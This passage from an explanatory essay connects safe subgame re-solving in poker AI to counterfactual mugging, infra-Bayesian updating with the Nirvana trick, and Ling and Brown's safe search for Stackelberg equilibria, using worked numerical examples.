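Safe re-solving still requires an ex ante calculation. Before the agent can use opt-out payoffs, it needs a strategy for the rest of the game and the opponent's value for each hand. Even DeepStack, which had no blueprint, relied on networks trained in advance. Replanning during play reduces the remaining work, but it can't recover information about other branches that nobody has computed.

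*Towards a New Decision Theory* has a harder version of this problem. Dai's agent needs to know how its output would affect every program that contains or predicts it, and Dai simply assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that can estimate this. In poker, the rules specify the possible histories, and the worst-case standard specifies how the opponent responds. Re-solving can work with definite numbers only because it assumes so much about how the agent's policy affects the rest of the world.

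### The missing term in counterfactual mugging

Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays after tails, and suppose that Omega pays $10,000 with the same probability after heads. The value of the policy before the toss is

*V*(*p*) = ½ × (−100*p*) + ½ × 10,000*p* = 4,950*p*.

An agent that updates on the coin and replans after tails maximises −100*p*, so it refuses. Its belief that the coin landed tails is correct, so better beliefs won't help, and there is no tie to break. The agent goes wrong by the ex ante standard because *p* also appears in the term for heads, and updating removes that term.

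To keep the policy's value, the agent has to maximise −50*p* + 5,000*p* even after it sees tails. To do this, it needs to know that the $5,000 from the heads branch depends on what it does now. If it only remembers that the original plan earned $5,000 there, and adds that amount to its objective as a constant, it maximises 5,000 − 50*p* and still refuses.

An opt-out payoff also protects value in branches the agent hasn't reached, and it is a single number for each hand. It can be a constant because it acts as a limit that the agent never exceeds, so the agent doesn't need to know how exceeding it would change the opponent's earlier choices.

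A limit on Omega's payoff could also protect the policy in counterfactual mugging, but it would have to guarantee Omega at least $100 after tails, the amount it receives if the blueprint is to pay. The usual safety condition would treat Omega as an opponent and require that it receive no more than $100. Refusing to pay satisfies that condition, since Omega then receives nothing, but it lowers the agent's expected payoff before the coin flip by $4,950.

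The proof of the safety theorem also fails here. It assumes that changes inside the subgame leave payoffs elsewhere unchanged and can affect the rest of the game only through the opponent's choices. But Omega's payment after heads depends directly on what the agent would do after tails. An ordinary opt-out payoff would therefore give the agent the wrong kind of protection, even with a perfect blueprint and unlimited computing time.

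### An update that keeps value from other branches

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making with an updating rule that keeps track of branches the agent hasn't reached. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, present it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) as a way to act well in a world too complicated to model exactly. The agent considers a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them, and picks the policy with the best worst case.

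They illustrate the updating rule with an agent that sees a fair coin and says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

- In COPY, it scores 1 if it names the side that the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it scores 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it scores 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

Suppose the agent would say "tails" if the coin landed tails, but it has seen heads. Saying "heads" scores 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" scores 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent considers only the heads branch, both answers have a worst case of 0, so they seem equally good.

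The tails branch breaks the tie. Saying "tails" there adds ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the expected score in COPY and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent keeps these two numbers and adds half its heads-branch score to each.

| Answer after heads | Total in COPY | Total in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

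The agent should therefore say "tails", as it would have decided before the toss. For each environment, the update has to keep the unnormalized probability of what the agent saw and the expected reward from everything it didn't see.

The same bookkeeping finds the optimum in Coin Toss. Suppose the opponent plays a fraction *a* of their Heads coins and a fraction *b* of their Tails coins. The "play" branch contributes (*a* − *b*)(*q* − 1/2) to the agent's average winnings, and the "sell" branch contributes (*a* − *b*)/4. If the agent ignores the "sell" branch, its best worst case is at *q* = 1/2. If it keeps that branch's contribution for every *a* and *b*, the total is

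(*a* − *b*)(*q* − 1/4),

and the best worst case is at *q* = 1/4.

This does better than the ordinary opt-out method because the agent remembers the value of selling, instead of the value of playing under the blueprint. It also needs much more information, since the infra-Bayesian agent stores a value for every strategy the opponent might be following, while the opt-out method stores only one number for each hand. One number per hand is enough for re-solving because a poker opponent remembers their own cards and actions, so their best response can treat each information set separately.

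The agent's plans for other branches also limit infra-Bayesian updating. Suppose the agent in the coin-naming game plans to say "heads" whatever it sees, which has a worst case of 0.25. Changing only its answer after heads lowers the worst case to 0, and changing only its answer after tails leaves it at 0.25. The agent has to change both answers to reach 0.5. An agent that improves one branch at a time while holding the others fixed can therefore miss a better plan, and so can an agent that re-solves one subgame.

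These figures are for policies that don't randomise, as in Diffractor and Vanessa's theory. By randomising, an agent in the coin-naming game could guarantee itself 0.625 if it always said "tails" after tails and said "heads" a quarter of the time after heads. Diffractor and Vanessa represent random choices by putting a random number generator in the environment, and the Coin Toss calculation above assumes that the opponent can't see its output.

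In counterfactual mugging, Omega's payment depends on the agent's policy as well as its actions, so Diffractor and Vanessa add a device they call the Nirvana trick. They use one environment with a fixed prediction that the agent will pay and another with a fixed prediction that it will refuse. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it gets an infinite reward, so that environment can't be the worst case.

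After tails, the stored value from the heads branch is $5,000 if Omega predicted payment and $0 if it predicted refusal. If the agent pays, its worst case is the environment where Omega predicted correctly, which gives a total of $5,000 − $50 = $4,950. If the agent refuses, its worst case is $0. The agent therefore pays. Without the stored values, it would compare −$50 with $0 and refuse.

A constant is enough here because each prediction has its own, and the agent's choice determines which one counts. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy say the trick needs some repair to work in general. A version with infinite rewards covers any such problem but makes the mathematics less tidy, while a finite version covers fewer problems. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy claimed that infra-Bayesianism solves counterfactual mugging and the other puzzles that had motivated updateless decision theory,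 which nobody had fully formalised.

### When the opponent's gain isn't the agent's loss

Counterfactual mugging needs a floor on what Omega receives. In *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Ling and Brown (2021) found that floors are also necessary in ordinary games where both players can gain or lose together. In these games, the agent commits to a strategy, and the opponent learns it and plays a best response. Researchers have used such models to plan airport patrols and protect wildlife from poachers.

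Replanning is safe if it doesn't lower the agent's expected payoff when the opponent best-responds. The opponent responds to the strategy that the whole replanning procedure produces, much as Omega responds to the agent's program in Dai's version of the mugging.

In Ling and Brown's first example, a chance move sends the opponent left or right with equal probability. The opponent can leave, which ends the game, or stay and enter a subgame. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

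| Direction | Opponent leaves | Opponent stays, blueprint | Opponent stays, after unsafe search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Right | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Against the blueprint, the opponent stays on the left and leaves on the right, so the agent averages 1.5. Unsafe search improves the agent's payoff in both subgames. But the opponent now leaves on the left, where they would lose 1 by staying, and stays on the right, where they can get 4, so the agent's average falls to 0.5.

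The safety condition from zero-sum games doesn't prevent this. It forbids the change on the right, because the opponent's value rises from 0 to 4, but it allows the change on the left, where that value falls from 1 to −1. The opponent then leaves in both cases and the agent averages 1, still less than under the blueprint.

The agent needs to keep the opponent's value at least 0 on the left, so that they still enter, and at most 2 on the right, so that they still stay out. If it does, the opponent makes the same choices as before. The agent still gets 2 on the right, and on the left it can choose whichever strategy gives it the most while keeping the opponent's value at least 0. The blueprint is one of those strategies, so the agent's average can't fall below 1.5.

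In longer games, Ling and Brown first compute the opponent's best response to the whole blueprint. They then set lower bounds on the opponent's values at the points that response reaches, and upper bounds on the opponent's values elsewhere. If the opponent's best action is worth 3 and the next best is worth 2, their method can keep the best action's value at 2.5 or more and the other's at 2.5 or less.

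If one action can lead to several subgames, the agent has to divide the slack among them. In another example, the opponent gets 0 by leaving. Staying leads at random to one of two identical subgames, each worth 1 to both players. Searching in either subgame would raise the agent's payoff there to 2 and lower the opponent's to −1. If the agent searches in only one subgame, the opponent averages 0 by staying. Assuming ties go in the agent's favour, the opponent still stays, and the agent averages 1.5. If the agent searches in whichever subgame comes up, the opponent expects −1 from staying and leaves, so the agent gets nothing. Requiring the opponent's payoff to be at least 0 in both subgames prevents this.

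These floors and ceilings make it safe for the agent to use beliefs about the opponent's earlier play. The standard opt-out gadget leaves the opponent's probabilities out of its opening chance move, because the opponent might have played differently. Ling and Brown include the probabilities from the opponent's best response to the blueprint. The limits keep this response optimal, so the new strategy doesn't make the agent's beliefs false.

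But the guarantee is weaker than in a zero-sum game because it depends on the opponent choosing well. In poker, an opponent who departs from the best response can only help the agent, but in the left–right game, an opponent who leaves on the left by mistake reduces the agent's payoff by at least 1. The agent must also know the opponent's payoffs, since it can't calculate the floors and ceilings from its own.

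Ling and Brown tested the method in three kinds of game. In one, the players choose actions in an opening game and then play one of up to 100 follow-up games. When the opening had two actions per player and there were 100 follow-up games with 100 actions per player in each, the agent averaged about 1.17 with the blueprint and 1.67 with safe search. A solver run on the whole game for 1,000 seconds reached at most 1.41, while safe search took no more than 20 seconds per subgame.

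Solving the whole game sometimes gave better results than safe search. In five-card Goofspiel, where tied bids waste the prize and both players can gain by avoiding ties, safe search raised the agent's payoff from 5.03 to 5.29. Solving the whole game eventually reached 5.65, but took five hours and over 50 GB of memory. In a version of Leduc hold'em with a 10% fee on winnings, safe search improved on the blueprint in all five sizes tested, by at most about 0.006. The whole-game solver did better than safe search in the smallest size.

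Relaxing the limits helped at first because it gave the agent more freedom. But when Ling and Brown relaxed them too far in Leduc, search became unsafe.

They also point out that the agent may need to make threats it would prefer not to carry out. It can influence the opponent's move in the opening game by committing to a follow-up strategy that would hurt both players if the opponent chose differently. An agent that solved the follow-up game afresh would drop the threat, and the opponent would know this in advance. Capping the opponent's value in the follow-up game requires the agent to keep the threat strong enough to work, even after the opponent has ignored it.
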